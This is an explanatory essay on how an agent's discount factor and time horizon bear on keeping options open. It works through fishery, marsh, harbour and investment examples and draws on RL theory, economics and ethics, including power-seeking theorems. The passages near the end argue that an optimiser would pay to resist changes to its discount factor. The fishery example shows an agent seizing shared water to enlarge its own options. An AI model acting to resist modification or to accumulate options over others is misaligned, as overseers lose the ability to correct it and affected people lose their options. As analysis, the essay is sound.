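# How an AI system's time horizon affects its incentive to keep options open

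## What do short-sighted, far-sighted and keeping options open mean?

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that a rational system will keep its options open, avoiding acts that close off futures it may later want, because it cannot know what it will need. *Optionality Preservation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this case for AI systems that expect to exist for a long time. *An Informational Preservation Framework for Decision Making* goes further, claiming that under radical uncertainty about which futures will prove valuable, preserving possibilities "weakly dominates" eliminating them. In decision theory, that means preserving never does worse and sometimes does better, which could be true only if keeping a possibility required no sacrifice.

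Both versions depend on the unstated condition that the future matters to the agent. An agent's time horizon is, roughly, the stretch of the future that affects its present choices. If the horizon is short enough, the agent has no reason to keep its options open, however uncertain it is about the future. It is hard to tell from the literature how long the horizon must be to give the agent a reason, because researchers use "myopic", "horizon", "discount rate" and "option" for several different things.

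### A fishery with three states

The standard model of choice over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another, and rewards, which are numbers the agent receives as it acts. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from trial and reward, uses the MDP as its basic description of a task.

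For example, an agent might manage a fishery whose stock is healthy, thin or gone. When the stock is healthy, the agent has three options each season. It can fish gently, which earns a reward of 1 and leaves the stock healthy. It can overfish, which earns 1.5 and leaves the stock thin. A thin stock needs a season of rest, which earns nothing, before it is healthy again. Or the agent can catch all the fish, which earns 5 at once, but then the stock is gone for good and every later season earns 0.

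Which action is best depends on how the agent adds up rewards over time. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the usual rule. The agent maximises the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by γ. At γ = 0 only R₁ survives, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more far-sighted. To say that an agent of this kind "cares about" the future is shorthand for the size of the later weights in the sum.

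After discounting, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ). This number is called the effective horizon, the span over which rewards still matter much. In the fishery, it is also the value of fishing gently forever, so it can be compared directly with the 5 that the agent gets from catching all the fish.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (and value of fishing gently forever) | Weight of a reward delayed by 10 steps | Better choice |
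|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | strip |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | strip |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | fish gently |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | fish gently |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | fish gently |

The switch comes at γ = 0.8, where the effective horizon is exactly 5 seasons.

The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.9, rewards after the tenth step hold about 35% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps that contains all but a chosen small fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 1%, the horizon is 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99.

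No value of γ below 1 is far-sighted enough for every task. Marcus Hutter points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that any effective horizon is too short for some task. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that counts only reward with one that also counts the value of information, on small simulated problems in which observations help the agent decide. At γ = 0.9 the two behaved identically on a diagnosis problem and on a bandit problem (a choice among alternatives with unknown rewards), because discounting gave too little weight to the later rewards that the information would bring. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking planner succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on diagnosis and 22 on the bandit. On a third problem, which calls for a single kind of observation, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time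 at every γ, so a discount factor that was too short-sighted for the first two problems was sufficient for this one.

More patience doesn't always push an agent in one direction either. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork in which the left branch pays 10 at once and the right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the agent gives the 50 too little weight to wait for it, and above it, the later loss cancels too much of the gain. Agents at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 therefore both go left, but for different reasons, so an observer who sees only this cautious-looking choice learns little about how far-sighted the agent is.

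### Four things called myopia

In the textbook sense, myopia means a low discount factor, which affects only how much weight an agent gives to future rewards. A fishery manager with γ = 0.5 may predict perfectly that overfishing will empty the sea. The prediction doesn't change its choice, because the discounted value of the lost catches is less than the 5 it gets now.

An agent can instead have a fixed deadline. In the simplest case, it counts every reward up to some final step in full and counts nothing afterwards. If the fishery manager has a 20-season contract, fishing gently throughout earns 20, but fishing gently for 19 seasons and stripping the water in the last earns 24. With a 200-season contract, the manager fishes gently for 199 seasons and still strips the water in the last. An agent with γ = 0.9 and no deadline never strips the water, though its effective horizon is only 10 seasons.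 Deadlines are common in reinforcement learning, where many tasks come in episodes, such as plays of a game, that end and then start afresh.

Planning depth, which is easily confused with patience, is how many steps ahead the agent can compute. In a second fork from Samiei and colleagues, the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the right branch gives 200 after a delay of four steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the 200 at about 192 today. But if its planner searches only three steps ahead and has no other estimate of what lies beyond, the agent leaves the 200 out of its calculation and takes the 10, even though it gives future rewards a great deal of weight.

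Computation usually limits how deep an agent can plan. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) discusses planners that consider only action sequences of some fixed length. With four actions available at each step, an agent has over a million possible sequences of length ten, and every further step multiplies that number by four. Faster hardware or a better search method can therefore increase an agent's planning depth without changing γ.

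The difference matters when reading theorems about far-sighted agents. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies policies that are optimal for a given γ, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its results treat an agent as far-sighted when γ is near 1, and they assume that the agent has found the best policy. They don't cover an agent that can only compute what happens near its current state. Such an agent may have good reason to collect money or other general-purpose means because it cannot work out a direct route to what it wants.

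The fourth use of the word describes training in which developers score each action only on its immediate result. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on AI safety, distinguishes this myopic training from myopic cognition, in which a system's own reasoning ignores later steps. The essay warns that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it.

The training setup can also differ from what the designers want. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 scattered items on a grid and judged them mainly by the undiscounted total. When the items lay close together, the best-performing discount factor was 0.938, an effective horizon of about 16 steps. When they were more spread out, it was 0.969, or about 32 steps. The goal in both cases was to collect everything, but the discount factor that best helped the agent learn changed. Engineers often tune γ this way to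 help agents learn, so its value in a training run is weak evidence of how much anyone cares about the future, or of how any resulting system will weigh it.

### When zero means patient and when it means myopic

Economists distinguish the discount factor from the discount rate. NZIER's *A price on time* explains that the discount factor is the weight on a future cost or benefit, and the discount rate is the speed at which that weight falls over time. If the rate per period is r, the factor for one period of delay is γ = 1/(1+r). A rate of 5% a year gives γ ≈ 0.952 and an effective horizon of 21 years. A rate of zero gives γ = 1, which is perfect patience.

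The same reading applies to the "rate of pure time preference", the part of the economists' discount rate that reflects delay alone. In *A formula for success* (2020), a review of British practice by the consultancy Oxera, a rate of 0 gives equal weight to the wellbeing of people alive now and in the future. The UK government then used 0.5% a year. On its own, this rate corresponds to γ ≈ 0.995 and an effective horizon of about 200 years.

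Many AI texts, including those by Sutton and Barto and by Turner and colleagues, use "discount rate" for γ itself. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore describes an agent with "a time discount rate of zero" as myopic, meaning that it will never give up anything now for something later. An economist would use the same phrase for an agent that gives the year 3000 the same weight as next week. "Effective horizon" is also ambiguous. It can mean 1/(1−γ), which depends on how the agent weights future rewards, but *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* uses it for a measure of how much look-ahead a task demands, which depends on the task and the learning method.

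### Whose options?

An act is irreversible if it makes some previously reachable states permanently unreachable. For example, catching every fish is irreversible, while overfishing that leaves some fish is reversible because a season without fishing restores the stock.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's options at a state as the different patterns of visits to states over time that its policies can produce from there. From a healthy stock, the fishery manager has three options: stay at healthy, alternate between healthy and thin, or go to gone and remain there. The manager also has three from a thin stock, because resting leads back to all of them, but only one from an empty sea. Their measure POWER is the best result the agent could get from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. An agent with γ = 0 has no incentive to keep options open, because it takes whatever gives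 the most reward in the next step, even if that leaves it with a single option from then on.

Whether an act is irreversible depends on what we include in a state. If a state included the date or the fuel already burned, every act would be irreversible and the word would be useless. An irreversible act can also open more options than it closes. For example, building a harbour on a wild shore destroys the wild shore but makes many other things possible.

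A larger problem is that the options counted so far are all the agent's. In an MDP, everything outside the agent, including other people, is part of its environment. Suppose a village fishes the same water. The three states do not record whether the villagers can still fish, and the manager's rewards do not depend on it.

Suppose the manager now seizes the water, fences it off and turns the village's boats away. The manager's options have grown, because it can still do everything it could do before and can also lease the water or leave it idle. The villagers' options have shrunk, because they can no longer fish. The manager may be right to class the seizure as reversible, since it can take the fence down whenever it likes, but the villagers can't take it down. A rule against irreversible acts would therefore permit the seizure if reversibility were judged only by what the manager can undo.

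Catching all the fish destroys both the manager's options and the village's, while fishing gently can preserve both. A binding quota takes options away from the manager and may secure some for the village. Some argue that an uncertain, long-lived system should keep its options open because it cannot foresee its own needs. This argument supports preserving the manager's options, but it needs a further premise to support preserving the villagers', such as the one in *Optionality Preservation* that other agents are worth keeping around for the novelty they produce.

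## When is it worth paying to keep an option open?

Keeping an option open usually means giving something up. The fishery manager who leaves the fish in the sea gives up the 5 it could earn today. That manager knows exactly what each action will bring, so its best choice depends only on γ. Most choices about irreversible acts are harder. Someone deciding whether to drain a marsh, for example, often doesn't know what the intact marsh will be worth, but can expect to know more later.

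Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the benefits of a natural site has a stronger case for postponing its development than the standard calculation implies. That calculation replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average and compares the totals, ignoring the possibility of learning more later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, used this method.

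Arrow and Fisher called the value of later learning "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept that depended on attitudes to risk. Many economists have since dropped the "quasi". Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) popularized a closely related idea among economists who study firms. A firm that could build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it builds.

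### Six now, or news later

Suppose that draining a marsh yields a reward of 6 today but permanently destroys the marsh. If the agent waits one step, it learns whether the intact marsh is worth 20 or 0, with equal probability, and can then still drain it for the same reward.

An agent that waits will keep the marsh after good news and drain it after bad news. It gets 20 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 13, which is worth 13γ today because it comes one step later. Waiting therefore beats draining now when 13γ is more than 6, or when γ is above about 0.46.

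Now suppose the agent will learn nothing new by waiting. At the next step, it will keep the marsh, because its average of 10 exceeds the guaranteed 6 from draining it. Waiting is then worth 10γ, which beats draining now only when γ is above 0.60.

The option value is the difference between the two cases, 3γ. It comes entirely from the half of the time when the news is bad. An agent that gets the news then drains the marsh and collects 6, whereas an agent that doesn't is left with a worthless marsh.

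| γ | Drain now | Wait, no news coming | Wait, news coming | Best choice if news is coming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | drain |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | wait |
| 0.7 | 6 | 7 | 9.1 | wait |
| 0.9 | 6 | 9 | 11.7 | wait |

The prospect of news changes the agent's decision only when γ is between 0.46 and 0.60. Below that range, the agent is too impatient to wait even for useful news, and above it, the agent would keep the marsh even if no news were coming.

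Option value can't be negative, because an agent that receives news is free to ignore it. Fisher derives this from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average payoff from choosing after the news (13 in the marsh) is at least as large as the average payoff from the best choice made before it (10). Option value also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The agent in the example values an even chance of 20 or 0 at 10, and at γ = 0.5 it still gives up a certain 6 to wait for the news.

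### A valuable option can still be too expensive

At γ = 0.4, the agent should drain the marsh even though its option value is 1.2. This is easy to miss, partly because economists measure option value in two ways, which *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning, given that the agent has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with having to choose now or never.

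In the marsh, Dixit and Pindyck's measure is 0 at γ = 0.4, where the agent doesn't use its chance to wait. At γ = 0.5, it is 0.5, while Arrow and Fisher's measure is 1.5. The two measures are equal from γ = 0.6 upwards. Fisher claimed that they were formally equivalent, but some terms in his derivation cancel only if the agent would wait even without news. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate (2005) with correcting this error.

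So if Dixit and Pindyck's measure is positive, the agent should wait, while Arrow and Fisher's has to be compared with the gain from acting now. Traeger shows that the full comparison also needs the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. In the marsh example this is zero, because an agent that postponed and learned nothing would never drain the marsh. It is positive in one of Traeger's examples, a project that costs 1 and is equally likely to return 4 or 0. Investing at once yields an average profit of 1. Postponing by one step without learning yields the same profit later, which is worth γ now, so no agent with γ below 1 would postpone. If the agent learns the outcome while it waits, it invests only in the good case, and waiting is worth 1.5γ. An agent that can learn this way should therefore postpone if its γ is above two-thirds,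 even though investing at once is profitable on average.

How long an agent will wait depends heavily on γ. If the agent can learn and collect the marsh's value only after n steps, waiting is worth 13γⁿ. An agent with γ = 0.9 will wait at most 7 steps, and one with γ = 0.99 at most 76. Both limits are about three-quarters of the agent's effective horizon.

Higher stakes lengthen the wait, but for an impatient agent they have to be enormous. Suppose the news takes 50 steps. To make waiting worthwhile at γ = 0.99, the marsh has to be worth about 14 in the good case. At γ = 0.9 it has to be worth more than 2,300. (A discount rate that declines with distance would give late news more weight than these figures do.)

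### What option value needs besides uncertainty

Keeping an option open is justified only if the future is uncertain, giving up the option would be irreversible, the agent can learn more by waiting, and it can still act on what it learns. Uncertainty alone is often treated as sufficient, but the OECD lists the first three conditions in its discussion of how cost–benefit analysis should treat uncertain and irreversible choices, and the fourth is also necessary. We can test each condition by removing it from the marsh example.

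If the marsh is certain to be worth 10, waiting is worth 10γ and the agent has nothing to learn. If the marsh's value is uncertain but averages 10, and the agent won't learn it before choosing, waiting is still worth 10γ. The agent may have good reason to keep the marsh in both cases, because 10 later may be better than 6 now. But that reason comes from the marsh's average value and would be just as strong without any uncertainty.

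Irreversibility matters because an agent that can undo an act has no need to postpone it. Suppose the agent could restore the marsh at the next step by handing back the 6. It would drain now, and restore the marsh only if the news was good. This plan is worth 6 + 7γ, which is more than 13γ for every γ below 1. Chetty (2004), in *Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment*, makes the same point about firms, which would have no reason to delay a project if they could recover all the money they put into it.

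The last requirement fails when the agent has to commit before the news arrives, or when the news couldn't change its decision. If the marsh will turn out to be worth either 20 or 8, the agent will keep it either way, so learning the actual figure is worth nothing. For the same reasons, leaving a human veto in place has option value only if people may learn of a reason to use it while they still can.

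These requirements also count against the appeal to radical uncertainty in *An Informational Preservation Framework for Decision Making*, because the more radical the uncertainty, the less obvious it is that the agent will learn what it needs to know in time to act on it.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if the agent can learn something without taking the irreversible action. If an agent must drain some land to find out what drained land is worth, it learns nothing by waiting. The best way to learn may then be an irreversible trial, which a cautious agent would keep small.

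The value of waiting also depends on whose gains and losses the decision-maker counts. The planner in Fisher's model subtracts the environmental costs of development from its benefits, whoever bears those costs. Dixit and Pindyck's model uses nearly the same algebra, but its firm counts only its own profits. Suppose the 20 from an intact marsh would go to neighbours whom the agent's rewards leave out, like the villagers in the fishery. Waiting then brings the agent only a delayed 6, so it drains the marsh at once at every γ below 1, however much it expects to learn.

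### When patience favours the irreversible act

In the fishery and the marsh, the irreversible act brings its benefits immediately and its harms later, so a more patient decision-maker has more reason to hold back. Many other irreversible acts, such as building a harbour on a wild shore, are expensive now and bring benefits over many years. The OECD points out that the costs of an investment can also be irreversible, and mentions fishing fleets, which economists often cite as an example since a trawler has few other uses.

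Suppose the harbour costs 10 today and pays 1 at every later step. The payments are worth γ/(1−γ) today. That is 9 when γ = 0.9, so building loses 1, but 99 when γ = 0.99, so building gains 89. The agent should build only if γ is above 0.909, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 11 steps.

The agent at γ = 0.9 puts no value on the shore. It leaves the shore wild out of neglect, which keeps open every option that depends on the wild shore. If someone offered it 1 for the right to pave the beach today, it would accept. A patient agent that also puts no value on the shore will build on it and permanently destroy the wild shore.

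Whether a more patient agent keeps an option open depends on when the benefits and losses from the irreversible act arrive. As an agent becomes more patient, it will give up some irreversible acts that bring quick gains and take up others that it used to find too slow. The second kind includes most large construction projects and nearly any long-term programme that uses up land or other resources at the start.

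*Interest Rates, Irreversibility, and Backward-Bending Investment* (Chetty, 2007) shows that if firms can learn by waiting, raising interest rates can increase irreversible investment when rates are low and reduce it when they are high. A higher rate makes future revenue worth less, which discourages investment, but it also makes delay more expensive, which encourages firms to invest now instead of waiting for information. An interest rate is a price firms face, not a measure of their patience, but it enters the calculation in the same place as an agent's impatience, through the discount factor γ = 1/(1+r).

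His 2004 working paper illustrates the model with a plant that costs 100 to build and brings in either 140 or 80 one period later. In a simplified version of his example, a firm is 95% confident that the plant will bring in 140, and waiting one period before building would reveal for certain which amount it will be.

| γ | Interest rate | Value of building now | Value of waiting for news | Best choice |
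|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 43% | −4.1 | 0 | never build |
| 0.75 | 33% | 2.8 | 3.6 | wait |
| 0.90 | 11% | 23.3 | 22.2 | build now |
| 0.99 | 1% | 35.6 | 36.3 | wait |
| 1.00 | 0% | 37.0 | 38.0 | wait |

This firm builds at once only when γ is between about 0.78 and 0.97. Chetty's rule explains both ends of the range. The firm should build now if the project is profitable on average and waiting would increase the expected undiscounted profit by a smaller percentage than the interest rate. At γ = 0.9, waiting adds 6% to the profit, which is less than the 11% interest rate, so the firm builds. At γ = 0.99, waiting adds only 3%, but the interest rate is 1%, so the firm waits. At γ = 0.75, the plant barely breaks even on average, so avoiding the one bad case in twenty adds 73% to the profit, and the firm waits even though the interest rate is 33%.

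More confident firms invest over a wider range of interest rates. When Chetty adds up the investment of firms with different degrees of confidence, the total first rises with the interest rate and then falls. At a rate of zero, no firm in his basic model invests in the first period, because waiting costs nothing and brings information. He recognises that real investment doesn't vanish at low rates. A firm has almost nothing to learn by waiting to replace a worn-out machine, and a firm that waits may lose profits to competitors. With these additions, investment still rises and then falls as the rate increases, provided the other costs of delay aren't too large.

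The evidence he reviews, from industries such as mining and real estate, indicates that firms adjust the timing of their investments when interest rates change. He adds that this doesn't directly establish how much the effect matters for total investment in the economy.

### When expected learning calls for less caution

In the marsh example, expecting to learn more later could only make the agent more willing to wait. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. It holds reliably only for simple choices, so expecting to know more later isn't always a reason to be more careful now. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some of the standard conclusions need changing when the agent can choose how much to develop, instead of having to develop everything or nothing.

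*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general test for whether an agent that expects news should do less of something today. The test depends on how the future value lost by doing a little more today varies with the agent's beliefs. After the news, an agent that now thinks an outcome 50% likely may think it 90% or 10% likely. If the loss is a convex function of belief (its graph bends upward), this spread in beliefs raises the average loss, and the agent should do less today. If the graph bends downward, the agent should do more.

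For the marsh, the graph always bends upward. If p is the probability that the marsh is worth 20, draining it today gives up the larger of 20p and 6 at the next step. This loss stays at 6 until p reaches 0.3, then rises with p. The loss is 10 at p = 0.5, but the average of the losses at p = 0 and p = 1 is 13. The difference between 13 and 10 is the 3 in the option value.

Pollution is different because using more today both closes off choices and adds directly to later harm. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a society that uses a useful but possibly toxic substance in two periods. The damage depends on how much has built up, and scientists learn more about how harmful each unit is before the second period. They ask whether the society should use less in the first period because it expects better science.

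The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on how much the society will want to use now. Better science will let the society adjust its later use to the true danger, which makes the second period better on average and weakens the case for using less now. But because later use will depend on what the science finds, the society's outcomes in the second period will vary more, and a society that saves against future risk will want to protect itself by using less now.

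Two properties of v, the function that turns second-period consumption into wellbeing, determine which effect is larger. Risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much the society dislikes a gamble compared with receiving its average result for certain. Prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly the society increases its saving when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues show that expected learning justifies more early caution only if P is at least 2A.

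With the commonly used power utility functions, relative risk aversion is a constant ρ. Absolute risk aversion is then A = ρ/c and absolute prudence is P = (ρ+1)/c, where c is consumption, so P exceeds 2A only when ρ is below 1. When ρ is exactly 1, which is logarithmic utility, expected learning makes no difference. Empirical estimates of ρ run from 0.1 to 100, and economists would need a value of about 30 to explain the high average return on shares compared with safe assets. If ρ is that high, expecting better science is a reason to use more of the substance today, at least while the irreversibility constraint doesn't bind.

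Their simulations test how learning and irreversibility affect first-period use. They compare a society that will learn nothing with one that will receive a signal shifting the odds between two levels of harm from 50:50 to 70:30. At ρ = 0.5, the prospect of this signal reduces first-period use from 10 to 4. If the society also can't remove the substance faster than it decays naturally, use falls below 2. At ρ = 2, the prospect of learning increases first-period use when removal is possible. When removal isn't possible, a slightly better signal lowers use at one level of information and raises it at another.

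*The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but confirms that it fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. With power functions, this unwillingness is the same thing as a high ρ. Gollier and colleagues prove that when P is at least 2A and their condition guarantees early caution, adding irreversibility doesn't reverse that caution.

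Caution can also be irreversible. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's work on climate policy, in which a country that has built equipment to cut emissions can't quickly get its money back if the damage turns out to be small. Expecting to learn more about the damage is therefore also a reason to delay building the equipment. Building and waiting each close off some options, so the country can't choose between them just by trying to keep its options open.

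### A prize that keeps improving

Chetty's rule resembles an old forestry result, which says that an owner should cut a growing tree when its growth rate falls to the return available elsewhere. An agent with γ = 1 loses nothing by waiting, so its return elsewhere is zero and it should never cut a tree that never stops growing.

Suppose an agent can take a prize only once, and the prize is worth n/(n+1) if the agent takes it at step n. The value is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on, approaching 1. At γ = 0.9, the discounted values at the first four steps are 0.450, 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525, so the agent does best by taking the prize at step 3.

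More patient agents wait longer, but the wait grows only roughly with the square root of their effective horizon. Moving from step n to step n+1 is worthwhile as long as (n+1)² is smaller than the effective horizon. An agent with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps takes the prize at step 31, and one with a horizon of a million steps at around step 1,000.

At γ = 1 there is no best step at which to take the prize, because waiting one more step always improves it. The agent therefore never takes it and ends up with nothing, which is worse than taking it at step 1. This happens without any uncertainty, and even though each decision to wait is correct when compared with taking the prize at that moment. A deadline would solve the problem, because the agent would take the prize at the last permitted step. A risk of losing the prize would also solve it. If the prize has a 10% chance of disappearing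 at each step, an agent with γ = 1 faces the same calculation as one with γ = 0.9 and a safe prize, and it also stops at step 3.

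## Is it irrational to discount the far future?

So far we have taken each agent's patience, γ, as given and worked out what it should do. The claim that a rational system *must* take the far future into account is stronger, because it implies that some values of γ are mistakes. If that claim is true, the manager with γ = 0.5 reasons badly when it strips the fishery, even though that is the best choice given its γ.

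Most reasons for discounting are uncontroversial. A later payment may never arrive, and money received today can earn interest. The dispute is about pure time preference, which means valuing something less only because it comes later.

### The case against pure time preference

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* that a difference in time alone gives no reason to care more about one moment of experience than another. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Derek Parfit later imagined a man who cares about pain as most people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Most people find this absurd, and opponents of pure time preference ask why distance in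 time should matter by itself if the day of the week doesn't.

Compounding makes the problem more vivid. In *Against Discount Rates*, Yudkowsky (2008) discounts by 5% per year and calculates that sparing one person from torture today would then justify the torture of 168 people a century later. Applied backwards, the same rate makes Giordano Bruno, who was burned at the stake in 1600, worth more than 1.2 billion people alive in 2008. This result is weaker as an argument about choice, since no agent can now change what happened in 1600, but anyone who claims that earlier people really matter more has to accept that conclusion.

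Yudkowsky also objects to designers who would give an AI a deadline of 1,000 years to keep the mathematics finite. He argues that such a system would let the galaxy explode in year 1,001. A commenter replied that this depends on the system's goal. If the goal is for people to have a world they like, and nobody likes living in a galaxy that will explode next year, the system has a reason to prevent the explosion.

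Refusing to discount has awkward results too. Ramsey calculated how much a nation should save if it weights all generations equally. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) adds that equal weights become meaningless when a limited stock has to last for infinitely many generations, because no equal share above zero is possible. Similarly, a perfectly patient agent has no best step at which to take a prize that keeps improving.

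### One life or many

Sidgwick defended a principle of prudence, that people should care equally about all parts of their own lives, and a separate moral principle, that one person's happiness counts as much as another's regardless of when they live. A low γ can violate either principle, depending on who gets the later rewards. If the fishery manager will still be there in 50 seasons, catching all the fish now is imprudent. If the later catches would go to villagers not yet born, it is unfair to them, though a manager about to retire could do it without being imprudent.

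Ramsey may have thought differently about personal and public discount rates. In a 1925 talk to a Cambridge discussion society, he said of the eventual cooling of the world that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, accepts the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and the right rate for public decisions in his paper.

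Prudence, which is concern for one's own future, is easily confused with impartiality, which gives everyone's welfare equal weight. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today, and they compare humanity to an imprudent teenager. But the teenager will live with the results, whereas nearly everyone who lives with humanity's choices will be someone other than the people who made them. Their main argument doesn't need the comparison. It relies on counting everyone's welfare equally and on the number of people still to come, which is about 100 trillion even if humanity stays on Earth and lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. A modest pure time preference would remove much of the weight this argument gives to the far future. For a constant stream of benefits, everything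 after the first century has about 90% of the total weight at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, but less than 1% at 5%.

Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which weakens over the decades, so people may not be irrational to care less about their distant selves. He suggested that we criticise great imprudence as a moral wrong done to the later person, rather than as irrational. Strotz had similarly described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals".

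### Would an impatient agent want to change?

On a view that goes back to David Hume, agents can use reason to work out how to get what they want and whether their plans fit together, but not to determine what they should want. An agent's γ is then part of what it wants. Telling it to care more about the year 3000 is a criticism of its values, like telling someone to care more about strangers. Strotz wrote, more bluntly, that anyone who finds all discounting for remoteness foolish must have had very strict training as a child.

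Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is a problem for this view, because his preferences are consistent too. A follower of Hume has to say that he makes no mistake in reasoning, and many philosophers won't accept that. They haven't settled the question, but we can predict what a capable system will do without an answer. A competent optimiser with γ = 0.5 will act on that value, whether or not it ought to have a higher one.

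That optimiser would not correct itself either, because it would judge any new discount factor by its current one. Suppose someone offers to raise the manager's γ from 0.5 to 0.99. After the change it would fish gently forever, which is worth 2 by its present weights, instead of catching all the fish now for 5. It would give up as much as 3 to avoid becoming more patient. A manager that already has γ = 0.99 would give up as much as 95 to avoid becoming less patient, since it would otherwise swap a future worth 100 for a catch worth 5.

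This result depends on how the weight of a benefit changes with delay. Suppose the weight depends on the benefit's distance from the present, and people choose the best plan by today's weights. Strotz showed that, if nothing surprises them, they can be sure to follow the plan later only if each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, as γ does. This is called exponential discounting. Ramsey had made the same point in 1928 with an example. If people at that time discounted the next fifty years at a higher rate than later years, they would compare benefits in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 would use the higher one.

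The usual alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a benefit t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. The weight falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Suppose the fishery manager can net a shoal in season 10 for a reward of 10, or wait until season 12 for a reward of 15. The table compares a hyperbolic manager with k = 1 and an exponential one with γ = 0.9.

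| Season of decision | Hyperbolic value of 10 in season 10 | Hyperbolic value of 15 in season 12 | Exponential value of 10 in season 10 | Exponential value of 15 in season 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 3.49 | 4.24 |
| 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.29 | 8.86 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 3.75 | 9.00 | 10.94 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 12.15 |

The hyperbolic manager plans to wait, loses its preference for waiting in season 7, and nets the shoal in season 10. The exponential manager sticks to its plan. One with γ = 0.8 would also stick to its plan, which is to take the 10, so a manager can be consistent without being patient.

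In season 0 the hyperbolic manager would give up as much as 0.24 to have someone lock away the nets until season 12. Strotz called this kind of self-binding precommitment. His examples were savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to have a nine-month salary spread over twelve months. The manager would be giving up value to remove one of its own options. An option can't have negative value for an agent that will later choose as it would now want to, but the hyperbolic manager can't count on doing that. Strotz thought people would bind themselves far more often if they weren't also unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, since that uncertainty makes them willing to give something up to keep choices open.

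Agents that can't bind themselves can still plan around their later behaviour. In Yudkowsky's example, your 2008 self pays a dollar to secure one outcome and your 2009 self pays another dollar to reverse it. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that consumers with changing tastes are in general open to this kind of exploitation. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that a 2008 self who foresees the reversal won't pay the first dollar. Strotz didn't consider such a conflict a sign of irrationality, as long as the agent allows for it.

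An agent that can rewrite itself has a more thorough remedy, which is to fix its weights to calendar dates, though this may not make it far-sighted. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described an agent that always gives full weight to the coming year, half weight to the next 99 years, and none to anything later. It would want to fix those weights to calendar dates. If it did so in 2026, then even in 2125 it would care about nothing after 2126. By contrast, if the hyperbolic manager fixed its weights in season 0, then by season 98 it would be as patient from one season to the next as an agent with γ = 0.99.

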